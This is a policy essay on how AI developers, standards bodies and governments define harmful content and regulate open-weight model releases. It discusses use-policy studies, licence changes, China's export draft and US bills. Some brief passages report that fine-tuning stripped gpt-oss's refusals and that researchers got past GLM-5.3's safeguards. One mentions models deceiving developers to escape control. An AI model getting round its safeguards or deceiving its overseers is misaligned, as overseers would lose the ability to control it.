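An American developer would normally refuse the story only if it defined harm by subject. On the influenza question, someone who judges by severity considers only the worst outcome and so has a reason to restrict anything about how the virus spreads, while someone who judges by marginal risk, or what the model adds, has almost no reason to. If the user instead asked which mutations would let a bird flu pass between people, a severity rule would call for refusal, but a marginal-risk rule would do so only if the model could go beyond the published literature, which has included the H5N1 papers since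 2012.

The definitions also change in different ways. A company can add a subject to its list at any time. Legal definitions change only when legislators or courts change the law, but they differ between countries, so a model with users in fifty countries is subject to fifty definitions. A fixed severity threshold covers more models as they become more capable. Marginal risk tends to fall as capable models spread, because each new model adds less to the risk that existing models already pose, so a rule based on marginal risk can loosen without anyone deciding that it should.

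### OpenAI's tests before it released gpt-oss

OpenAI calls its severity threshold "High" capability. In biology, a model reaches it if it gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned private versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. The fine-tuning removed nearly all the model's refusals of unsafe requests.

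OpenAI had already placed o3, one of its closed models, below High. The altered model did worse than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, and it led on that one by a single point. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. An internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in biology or hacking.

To estimate marginal risk, the researchers compared gpt-oss with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. The exception was a new test of finding and fixing mistakes in laboratory procedures, on which gpt-oss was clearly better than all three. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance what open models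 could do.

They also point out that they did not fine-tune the rival models or give them the same tools. An attacker could do both, so the comparison probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger addition than it was.

The choice of baseline is a bigger difficulty. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, and added the other two when they came out partway through the tests. Its finding therefore depended partly on what two Chinese companies had just published, and the same weights would have had a larger marginal risk a few months earlier. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that such comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

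OpenAI also chose the threshold, most of the tests and the people who judged the results. It consulted outside experts, but they could only advise. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the experts had marked as most urgent. Most open releases get less outside review than this.

Meta used similar reasoning a year later for Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model. The model's Hugging Face page, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, lists its scores on six biology and chemistry tests, all lower than those of Moonshot AI's much larger Kimi K3. Meta concluded that the release was unlikely to enable new threats. This is a sound argument about one release, but it depends on another developer having already released a more dangerous model.

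The Chinese developer Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has since helped the safety organisation Concordia AI write a more general version, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It combines severity with marginal risk. Its "red lines" are unacceptable outcomes in areas such as biological threats and hacking. A model that crosses one should stay unpublished, while a model well below the best closed models needs only light checks.

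Tse and colleagues argue that the threshold for open models should be lower than for closed ones, because attackers can fine-tune them and nobody can withdraw them. They would also consider how well a society can withstand the harm, so a model could be too dangerous to publish one year and acceptable the next. That makes sense if defences improve, but it leaves much to the judgement of whoever wants to publish.

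The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of careful release because Z.AI let vetted security partners test it before publishing the weights. Fasano and colleagues still got past the model's safeguards in most of their simulated tests.

### From GPT-2 to 127 forbidden uses

OpenAI set an early precedent in February 2019, when it announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It published a small version at once, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, outside researchers had published a model of the same size.

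OpenAI decided on its own to impose this restriction and, nine months later, to lift it. The harms it feared were not catastrophic and not always illegal, and it had little evidence of how likely they were. The lack of observed misuse was a reasonable but not a strong reason for release, because people who post machine-written spam rarely disclose that a machine wrote it.

As more companies released models, most wrote use policies. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers, 12 of which published the weights of their main model. Klyman listed every use that at least one developer forbade, 127 in all, and checked each policy against the list. Anthropic's policy named the most, with 69, and the Technology Innovation Institute's policy, from Abu Dhabi, named the fewest, with 6.

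These totals partly reflect how the policies are worded. Klyman counted a use only where a policy named it in nearly the same words as the list. All 30 policies also forbid illegal content in general, so a short policy can forbid almost as much as a long one.

The same caution applies to the study's finding that misinformation appears in 26 policies, while child sexual abuse and other harm to children appear in 21. Klyman suggests that some developers may respond more to political and reputational risk than to harm or legal liability. But child abuse images are illegal, so the other nine policies forbid them anyway. Most false statements are legal, so a developer who wants to forbid them has to do so explicitly.

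Developers of open models banned an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for developers of closed models. One explanation Klyman offers is that a developer loses little by banning a use when it can't see who breaks the ban. Another is that many open developers copy the same standard licence. The gap could also easily be due to chance, since the groups had only 12 and 18 companies and the standard deviations were 13.5 and 15.1.

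Many of the restrictions protect the developer rather than the public. Sixteen policies forbid customers from building a competing service, and another six forbid them from training other models on the outputs. The Star Chamber decree of 1586 similarly protected the interests of the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers.

Developers wrote these policies without input from users, and Klyman argues that they did so largely to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. There is little evidence of enforcement. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that in 2023 only 3 of 10 leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only 2 gave users any justification when they enforced them. Google later disclosed that it had taken no action under its policy on generative AI.

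Courts may also find that copyright does not protect model weights, which would make open developers' licences harder to enforce. Companies with lawyers will probably comply anyway, but an anonymous user with a downloaded copy has little reason to.

Klyman's study is a snapshot from April 2024, so it can't show whether the lists were growing. For that, one has to compare versions.

### What Meta changed between 2023 and 2026

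In July 2023, Meta published the *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, its first such policy for an open-weight language model that businesses could use. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) keeps most of it word for word.

| Clause | Llama 2 | Llama 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime, harassment, discrimination, malware | Ban | Same | None |
| Fraud, disinformation, defamation, spam, fake reviews | Ban | Same | None |
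| Private information | Ban on collecting or inferring it without legal rights and consents | Similar ban, with identity as a further example | Very little |
| Weapons | Ban on military uses, guns and illegal weapons | Adds activities covered by US biological and chemical weapons laws | Mostly clearer |
| Critical infrastructure and heavy machinery | Ban | Same | None |
| Removing safety measures | No clause | Ban | Wider |
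| Outside tools designed for unlawful or harmful conduct | No clause | Ban on using the model with them | Wider |
| People and companies based in the European Union | No separate rule | No licence for models that handle images as well as text | Fewer people may use the models |

The new weapons wording adds little, since making a biological weapon was already illegal and the older policy forbade illegal activity. The ban on removing safety measures does extend the policy, because it covers modifying the model as well as using it. Someone who fine-tunes away the refusals breaks the policy even if they never ask a harmful question. That could include a researcher testing how well the safeguards work.

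The clause on heavy machinery shows that a broad ban can stay in place even when no one defends it. Klyman points out that a robotics company using Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into robot commands could plausibly have broken the clause. Meta neither defined "heavy machinery" nor removed the term in 2025.

A company can also keep a written clause but stop applying it to some users. In November 2024 Meta said that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama, although its policy banned military uses. The Llama 4 policy still contains the ban, so comparing the policy texts alone would not reveal this exception.

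Meta then dropped its own licence and released Muse Glimmer in August 2026 under the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which contains no use policy. The model's page lists unlawful use and anything the licence prohibits as out of scope, but also refers users to a separate usage policy. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the change in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), calling the new licence "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

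Meta relaxed the licence's content restrictions but still trained Muse Glimmer to refuse harmful requests. Removing those refusals no longer breaks the licence.

Other developers had already moved the same way. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes a DeepSeek licence that forbade military, discriminatory and "inappropriate" uses, among others. DeepSeek instead released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025. Klyman had already found several unrestricted releases in 2024, including models from Microsoft, Mistral and xAI, and suggested that developers seeking commercial users might avoid use limits because cautious legal departments would choose a model without them. Such competition probably explains much of the later change too, since no developer had shown that misuse had become less likely.

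### Stability AI, Anthropic and OpenAI

Stability AI instead made its rules stricter. The licence for the original Stable Diffusion, an image model released in 2022, banned illegal uses, harmful falsehoods, discrimination, medical advice and some automated decisions, but not sexual images of adults. Stability AI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 July that year, covers the company's models even when people run them on their own machines. According to Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025), the policy introduced a ban on generating sexually explicit content.

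This change widens the restrictions more clearly than any other in these developers' policies, because it forbids material that is legal for adults in many countries and far from catastrophic. Sexual images of real people made without their consent cause serious harm, and a company might reasonably decide that it can't separate them from other sexual images. Still, a ban limited to real people would have been narrower. Civitai said it had worked until the deadline to protect as much content as possible, but it removed Stability's core models from its image generator the day before the policy took effect.

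Anthropic's models are closed, but its policy revisions show that a single document can add some restrictions while loosening others. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic announced a new section on malicious attacks on computers and networks, citing rapid advances in what its models could do. It also loosened its broad limits on political content, which had covered most campaigning and lobbying, to concentrate on deception and the targeting of voters. The growing danger is a good justification for the hacking section. The older political rule had apparently prohibited a good deal of harmless writing.

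A company's summary of its own policy changes can be misleading. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) lists revisions since 2022, and the January 2024 entry mentions clearer wording and more guidance for particular services. Klyman reports that OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses, but the entry doesn't mention this. Researchers who relied on such summaries would miss additions and removals.

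OpenAI also forbids much more on its own servers than it does for gpt-oss. Its October 2025 rules for hosted services prohibit academic dishonesty, political campaigning, and automated decisions about housing, jobs or medical care without human review. The single rule for gpt-oss covers these uses only where they are already illegal. If open developers added bans simply because bans are easy to add, we would expect the open model to have the longer list.

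In October 2025 OpenAI also published an open-weight model that lets the operator define harm. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model classifies text according to whatever written policy the operator supplies. A children's website could use it to block all sexual content, while a clinic could use the same weights and allow frank questions about contraception. A government could also use it to find criticism of itself, which is the problem Ball and Hackemann raise about alignment methods in general.

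### A standards body, a hosting site and its payment firms

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers that builds tests for AI, has tried to give developers a common list of harms. Its AILuminate benchmark, published in December 2024, measures how often a model gives unsafe answers in twelve categories, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, defamation and privacy. Two categories, sexual content and specialised advice such as medical or legal guidance, depend on context, since an answer that suits a medical service may not suit a children's toy.

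An April 2024 draft of the list had thirteen hazard categories, but MLCommons dropped the one on elections from the finished benchmark. The list isn't binding by itself, but Meta based Llama Guard 3, a model that filters unsafe requests and answers, on the draft categories. A committee's definition of harm can therefore reach products whose users don't know about the committee.

A hosting site has less freedom to define harmful content than a standards body, because other companies can put it out of business. In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme but fictional sexual content to satisfy payment firms. In May it also banned models that imitate real people, but its card processor still stopped serving it that month.

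Civitai made two more changes in July. It blocked visitors from Britain rather than try to comply with the country's Online Safety Act, and a week later it withdrew the Stability models. In four months, payment firms, a foreign legislature and a model developer had each changed what the site's users could make or see. Civitai's decisions seem to have depended less on its own view of harm than on which of these parties it could operate without.

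These changes widened the site's restrictions on subjects and people. The ban on imitating real people addressed a well-documented harm, but it is harder to identify what danger from the fictional material had grown. Payment firms don't have to explain their decisions to the public, and a user who disagrees with a firm can't vote it out or easily sue it.

### China, the United States and Britain

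China's rules contain the longest official list. The government's Interim Measures on generative AI, adopted in July 2023, require companies to act against illegal uses of their services. Guidance from a national standards committee in February 2024 lists 31 risks. Eight concern "core socialist values" and include subverting state power, promoting pornography and spreading false and harmful information. Nine concern discrimination, and the rest cover commercial wrongs, violations of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in sensitive services such as medicine.

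Some Chinese companies repeat this language in their rules for users. Klyman found that Baidu and DeepSeek both prohibited content that would "[overthrow] the socialist system" or damage the honour of the state. DeepSeek's MIT licence for R1 doesn't include these prohibitions, so they don't formally bind a foreigner who downloads the model, but the download still contains any restrictions DeepSeek trained into it.

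The guidance also limits excessive refusal. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions but no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones about subjects such as Chinese history and culture.

Z.AI's case shows how much the definition of harm depends on a document's purpose. Its framework with Concordia AI covers weapons, hacking and large-scale manipulation, and has no general ban on criticising the state. Z.AI must still follow the government's list when it offers a public service in China.

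The United States government has mostly let developers decide how their models handle lawful content, but it can set conditions as a customer. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and it names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that developers should not build into a model's answers. A supplier can meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing the instructions it gives the model, and the model may take a side if the user asks it to.

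The order covers only federal purchases, but as with the encryption export limits, it could also affect other customers if companies sell everyone the same version. It also treats some attempts to reduce harm as harmful. A developer that trains a model to avoid offending a minority may satisfy the discrimination clause in its own use policy but fail the government's test.

Britain has taken a narrower approach to child abuse images. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, possessing or supplying an image generator made or adapted to produce such images. The maximum sentence was five years. The images were already illegal, so the offence extended the law to the tools for making them without changing what content was prohibited.

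The words "made or adapted" set roughly the same limit as Mr Justice Birss's distinction between Popcorn Time and a tape recorder, so a general image model that someone could misuse falls outside the offence. Borderline cases will remain, such as a model adapted for adult pornography that also produces images of children. But the category is much easier to keep narrow than "harmful content", because a prosecutor has to connect the tool to one specific crime.

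| Government | Source of the definition | Who must comply | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Law and a national standards committee | Companies offering generative AI to the public | 31 risks, many of them political |
| United States | Presidential order | Suppliers of language models to federal agencies | Ideological bias built in by the developer |
| Britain | Bill in Parliament | Anyone who makes, holds or supplies the tool | Image generators made for child abuse |

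### Asking the public

Companies have also tried asking ordinary people what a model should do. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted more than 1,100 proposals and cast about 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported proposals into a set of principles and trained a model on them.

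The public's principles overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own, but put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. They also tended to describe good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes and did about as well as the comparison model on language and mathematics.

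That overlap suggests that a company's staff and a sample of the public agree on a good deal but would write noticeably different rules. The experiment is weaker evidence of their views on forbidden content, because participants were considering a chatbot's general behaviour. A developer can't use a vote on broad principles to decide whether a model should answer a question about bird flu. Anthropic also chose the participants' country, removed some statements and worded the final principles.

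In 2025, OpenAI ran a larger exercise in which more than 1,000 people from several countries compared a model's possible answers. The company checked their preferences against its own rules for model behaviour and revised some of the rules, but it still decided which revisions to accept. Klyman had argued a year earlier that such efforts are not enough to make companies legitimate judges of acceptable content, and the 2025 exercise does little to change that.

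A panel could widen a restriction as easily as narrow it. If 60% of participants dislike sexual stories, a majority vote would ban them for the other 40%, who might be the only people who wanted them. Panels are probably more useful for finding rules that hardly anyone supports, such as a ban left over from an old policy, than for deciding what a minority may read.

### Shared categories and disputed ones

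The table compares the forbidden uses in Klyman's 30 policies with the MLCommons benchmark and China's 2024 guidance.

| Category | Policies naming it, out of 30 | MLCommons, December 2024 | China, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 26 | No general category | Yes |
| Harassment and abuse | 26 | Partly, under hate and crime | Partly, under the rights of others |
| Discrimination | 21 | Partly, under hate | Yes |
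| Privacy | 21 | Yes | Yes |
| Child sexual abuse | 21, plus a general ban on illegal content in the rest | Yes | Yes, under the ban on pornography |
| Political content | 9, mostly on campaigning and lobbying | Elections in the draft, then dropped | Yes, on threats to the state |
| Medical advice | 8 | Depends on context | Accuracy only |
| Weapons | 7 | Yes, for weapons that kill indiscriminately | No separate entry |

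Child sexual abuse, invasion of privacy and attacks on people for who they are appear on nearly every list, whether written by a company, a committee or a government. Most of these harm an identifiable person, and many countries had laws against them before generative AI existed. The lists differ much more on politics, medical advice and sexual content for adults. Nine start-ups ruled out some political uses, for example, while Amazon, Google and Meta had no such rule. Klyman also found that some open developers forbade sexual content more broadly than Meta and Mistral, which restricted only prostitution and sexual violence.

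Weapons look like a disputed category in the table mostly because the use policies relied on general bans on crime. Many large developers also publish safety policies on severe risks, which describe what they will do if a model becomes dangerous enough. Zhang reports that, as of April 2026, nearly all of these safety policies set thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Authors therefore agree most when they define harm by severity or by a crime with a clear victim.

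Policies can use the same heading for different rules. The Technology Innovation Institute banned false information only if it could be verified as false and was meant to cause harm, while AI21 Labs and Inflection banned all misinformation. A satirist who invented a speech by a president could comply with the first policy and break the other two. Separately, researchers have run experiments to measure how often people disagree when they apply the same written definition to the same answer.

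## Government limits on releasing weights, 2023 to 2026

No American law requires developers to get permission before publishing model weights, although legislators, officials and companies have repeatedly proposed such limits since 2023. The European Union exempts most open models from some of its rules, but not the largest. In October 2026, China, whose companies publish the strongest open models, proposed export licences that would cover some of them.

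### American proposals from 2023 to 2025

In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a new federal body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models. They were already worried about open distribution, and had questioned Meta in June about the leak of its first LLaMA model. But their short outline did not explain how licensing would apply to published weights, and Congress never enacted it.

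President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations and directed the Commerce Department to study open weights. In July 2024 the department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, advised the government to monitor open models but not to restrict them, because the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. It did not rule out restricting them later. NTIA's chapter *Geopolitical Considerations* warned that "countries of concern" could build American open models into their military and intelligence work.

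California's legislature went further that August. Its bill SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. This duty of care extended to versions of a published model that others fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Open developers objected strongly to that extension. The drafters met another of their objections by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled.

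Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. The first objection could support a wider law as easily as a narrower one. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (2025) counts SB 1047 and Biden's order among the safety rules defeated by criticism about innovation, but that was only part of Newsom's stated reasoning.

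In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. A week earlier, the outgoing administration had issued an export rule for the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule did not cover published weights, and Trump's Commerce Department dropped it in May. After DeepSeek's success in January, Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology, but it did not pass. In July 2025 Trump's AI plan encouraged American companies to publish open models.

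California tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law covers fewer companies than the first attempt and requires less of them. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, whether their models are open or closed, but the law imposes no shutdown duty and doesn't require permission to publish a model. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to the bill, argues that open developers can meet the reporting duties even though they have lost control of their weights. According to the guide, an earlier version covered developers earning more than $100 million a year. The final law raised the figure to $500 million.

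### Europe's exemption and its limit

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must prepare technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who publish the weights under a free licence, along with information about the model's design and use, are exempt from the first two requirements.

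The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk" under the Act. The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add smaller models to the category. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not it publishes the weights. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

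A common estimate of the operations used in training is six times the number of parameters (the individual weights) times the number of tokens, or pieces of text. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25.

That is almost four times the EU's limit but well under half of California's. The EU's limit stays fixed unless the Commission amends it, so more open models lose the exemption as training runs grow.

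A developer can also lose the exemption through its licence. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence isn't free if it makes very large users negotiate separate terms. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, notes that new Chinese licences require some large commercial users to do this.

The EU AI Act does not prohibit developers from publishing a model once they have met their duties under the Act. But some duties are harder to meet with open weights, because developers cannot recall published copies. A cautious developer might keep a borderline model closed in Europe even though the law would have allowed its release.

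### June and July 2026: export controls and Kimi K3

On June 1, 2026, Trump signed an order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security." OpenAI published its own proposal for federal law the next day, and a bipartisan draft bill appeared the same week (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The order asked for a voluntary framework under which the government would see top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaimed any licensing requirement.

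On June 12, according to the same article, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. A weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce office described the measure as a ban on foreign use of two AI models. Both were closed models, so Anthropic could comply by restricting access to its servers, and officials could reverse the order 19 days later. A similar order would do little to restrict an open model that people had already downloaded. To address the same worry about an open model, officials would have to act before its weights were published, with less evidence and a more drastic measure.

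In mid-July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was cheaper than leading American systems and close to them in ability. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* then reported that officials had considered four ways of discouraging Chinese models in 2025:

- putting Chinese AI laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist, which a source said would effectively cut off American access without a licence;
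- issuing a security advisory that would discourage companies from using the models;
- letting American companies host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach;
- using powers over domestic supply chains to restrict them.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation blocked all four. Some of them, including White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the time K3 appeared, and officials more worried about national security had gained influence. American companies were also using Chinese models because domestic open alternatives were weaker, so a ban would have immediately hurt those companies.

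An anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI laboratories or their allies proposed a way to ban open models. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser writing as an advocate, said that the leading closed laboratories "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said he had taken part in no conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*.

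The White House settled on defending open weights while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, Trump's technology adviser, said companies could legitimately use distillation to make smaller, more efficient models, but he condemned covert, industrial-scale copying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for Chinese firms that engaged in such copying. British and American government testers reported that K3 was significantly worse at hacking than other leading models.

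The July industry letter supporting open weights came out of this dispute. It concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them, but argues that they increase competition and let customers own what they build (NVIDIA, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*). A copy that Microsoft (2026) posted in August adds that America's lead will depend more on a strong open ecosystem than on any one frontier model. According to Masnick (2026), a writer at the technology site Techdirt, OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but added their names days later, after their absence had become the focus of coverage. Their signatures are therefore weaker evidence of conviction than those of the original signatories, but they made it harder for either company to support a ban openly.

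### August to December 2026: the framework and the bills

In August the administration finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but kept it secret. Under the framework, companies may submit closed models for review before release. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, it states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once released. This protects published models but leaves some doubt about what officials might ask of an American developer that is about to publish one.

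The framework could not settle what to do about Chinese models, because it relies on companies that want the government's goodwill. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought leaving open models out of the framework could help Chinese companies.

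Congress considered several bills over the same months, none of which had become law by early December.

The Great American AI Act, drafted by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks and review them every year. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that these duties are largely the same as those in state laws. The Act's definition of a reportable safety incident is broader in that it doesn't require anyone to have been hurt, but narrower in that it omits cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control.

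In July Obernolte followed it with the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight of how companies develop and deploy frontier models. Its emergency powers apply to catastrophic risks, such as a risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. The next day two other representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most advanced models to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Homeland Security Department could order them to do so, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu.

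A few words in a shutdown duty could determine whether companies can publish model weights. If the duty covers only copies on the developer's own servers, as SB 1047's did after amendment, a company can still publish weights. If it covers every copy, no company can comply after publication, so the duty effectively bans open release even if the law never mentions open models.

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A month later, Politico obtained Anthropic's draft bill, which would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over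 $1 billion*). Safety advocates objected that this would make a dangerous model harder to stop and that Anthropic, often accused of wanting too much regulation, had not asked for enough. Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

On November 19 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It proposes safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't mention open weights, and the sponsors were still collecting comments on the text. They also want to let states pass stronger rules, the opposite of what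 the Senate draft proposed. Companies that don't want to follow different laws in each state have reason to object, and open developers have an additional reason because they can't keep a downloadable file out of one state.

The House committees published their report on Chinese models a day later, after seven months of work. Its recommendations are grouped under headings about building an American alternative, tracking which models are in use, sharing information on threats, punishing illicit copying and working with allies. There is no heading for a general ban on open weights. On December 2 the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open models because they lower costs in many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

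### China's draft export licences

Chinese developers kept publishing strong models after DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, although the government could have stopped them at any time. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) infers from this that officials had judged the risk of models such as Kimi K3 acceptable. Open release had spread Chinese technology abroad and helped start-ups attract money and staff when they lacked the chips to serve many customers themselves.

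Webster doubted that fear of dissidents would end this policy, because people in China go online under identity checks and surveillance, developers build political limits into their models, and running the best models at full capacity can require millions of dollars of hardware. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seemed more likely to end it, though as of August they had evidently not been enough. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping had called for encouraging open source but also for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster concluded that the Chinese government had not decided how to balance these goals.

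In *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, Shen (2026) reported analysts' warnings in early July that a change in regulation might be imminent. On October 1, in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted that China's most powerful models would not stay freely downloadable.

On October 16 the Chinese government proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control list, 23 of them in AI. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which translates parts of the draft, explains that a model would need an export licence if it met any one of three conditions:

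- its training used at least 10^26 operations;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on major public tests at the time of export.

The first two conditions are fixed, but the third changes as frontier models advance. The draft would ban all exports of models trained on what China calls core data.

China's draft controls the transfer of model weights, but not of weights that are already public. It covers new open releases, though the ministry lists them among the cases that can get an automatic licence. It doesn't restrict access through apps, websites or programming interfaces. The American framework, by contrast, reviews closed models and doesn't cover published weights.

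The ministry cited safety, saying it wanted to prevent the misuse of systems that can write malicious software on their own, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry also expected most AI technologies to remain freely exportable. Chinese analysts gave a more commercial reason in *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times that describes the revision as routine and says it would keep core technologies from flowing abroad. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October commentary from a Washington think tank, treats the draft as a sign that China may be moving away from its long-standing support for open weights.

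An automatic licence may not stop any releases, but since October 16 exporters have already had to register before exporting a listed technology. On October 23 the developer MiniMax announced that it had registered the open release of some of its models. Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism is a reason to watch this register closely. But the draft had no final version by late October, and it is too early to tell whether officials will refuse any licences.

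### Steady pressure or repeated failure?

The table scores each main step by its effect on open-weight developers, compared with the rules in force just before it. Any measure a row doesn't name stayed the same or isn't clear yet.

| Date | Step | Outcome by December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing outline | Never enacted | Would have widened all five measures |
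| October 2023 | Biden's reporting order | Revoked in January 2025 | Wider on people and stage, then narrower on both |
| July 2024 | NTIA's advice | Monitoring, no restriction | No change |
| September 2024 | SB 1047 | Vetoed | Would have widened all five |
| 2025 | Four federal options against Chinese models | Dropped that year | Would have widened people bound, and penalties in the case of liability |
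| August 2025 | EU duties for general-purpose models | In force | Wider on all five, with smaller open models partly exempt |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Wider on all five, but much less than SB 1047 |
| June 2026 | Export order on two Anthropic models | Lifted after 19 days | No change for open weights |
| August 2026 | Federal voluntary framework | In use | No change |
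| July to November 2026 | FRONTIER Act, Kill Switch Act, Senate draft, SAFE AI outline | Pending | Would widen stage and people bound; effect on published weights unsettled |
| October 2026 | China's export draft | Registration in force, licences proposed | Wider on people and stage; licences would also set a capability threshold |

A first rule scores as wider on several measures because no rule came before it. Most of the American entries are attempts at a first restriction, so they are evidence of how often people want one, but only weak evidence of whether restrictions grow once they exist.

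The American record fits both the view that proposals mostly fail and the view that steady pressure will eventually succeed. If someone proposes a ban three times a year and each proposal has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes within five years is 1 − 0.95^15, or about 54%. The four failures of 2025 don't rule out much higher odds. If each attempt had had a 30% chance of succeeding, all four would still have failed 24% of the time. These calculations treat the attempts as independent, which they probably weren't, since the same officials stopped all four.

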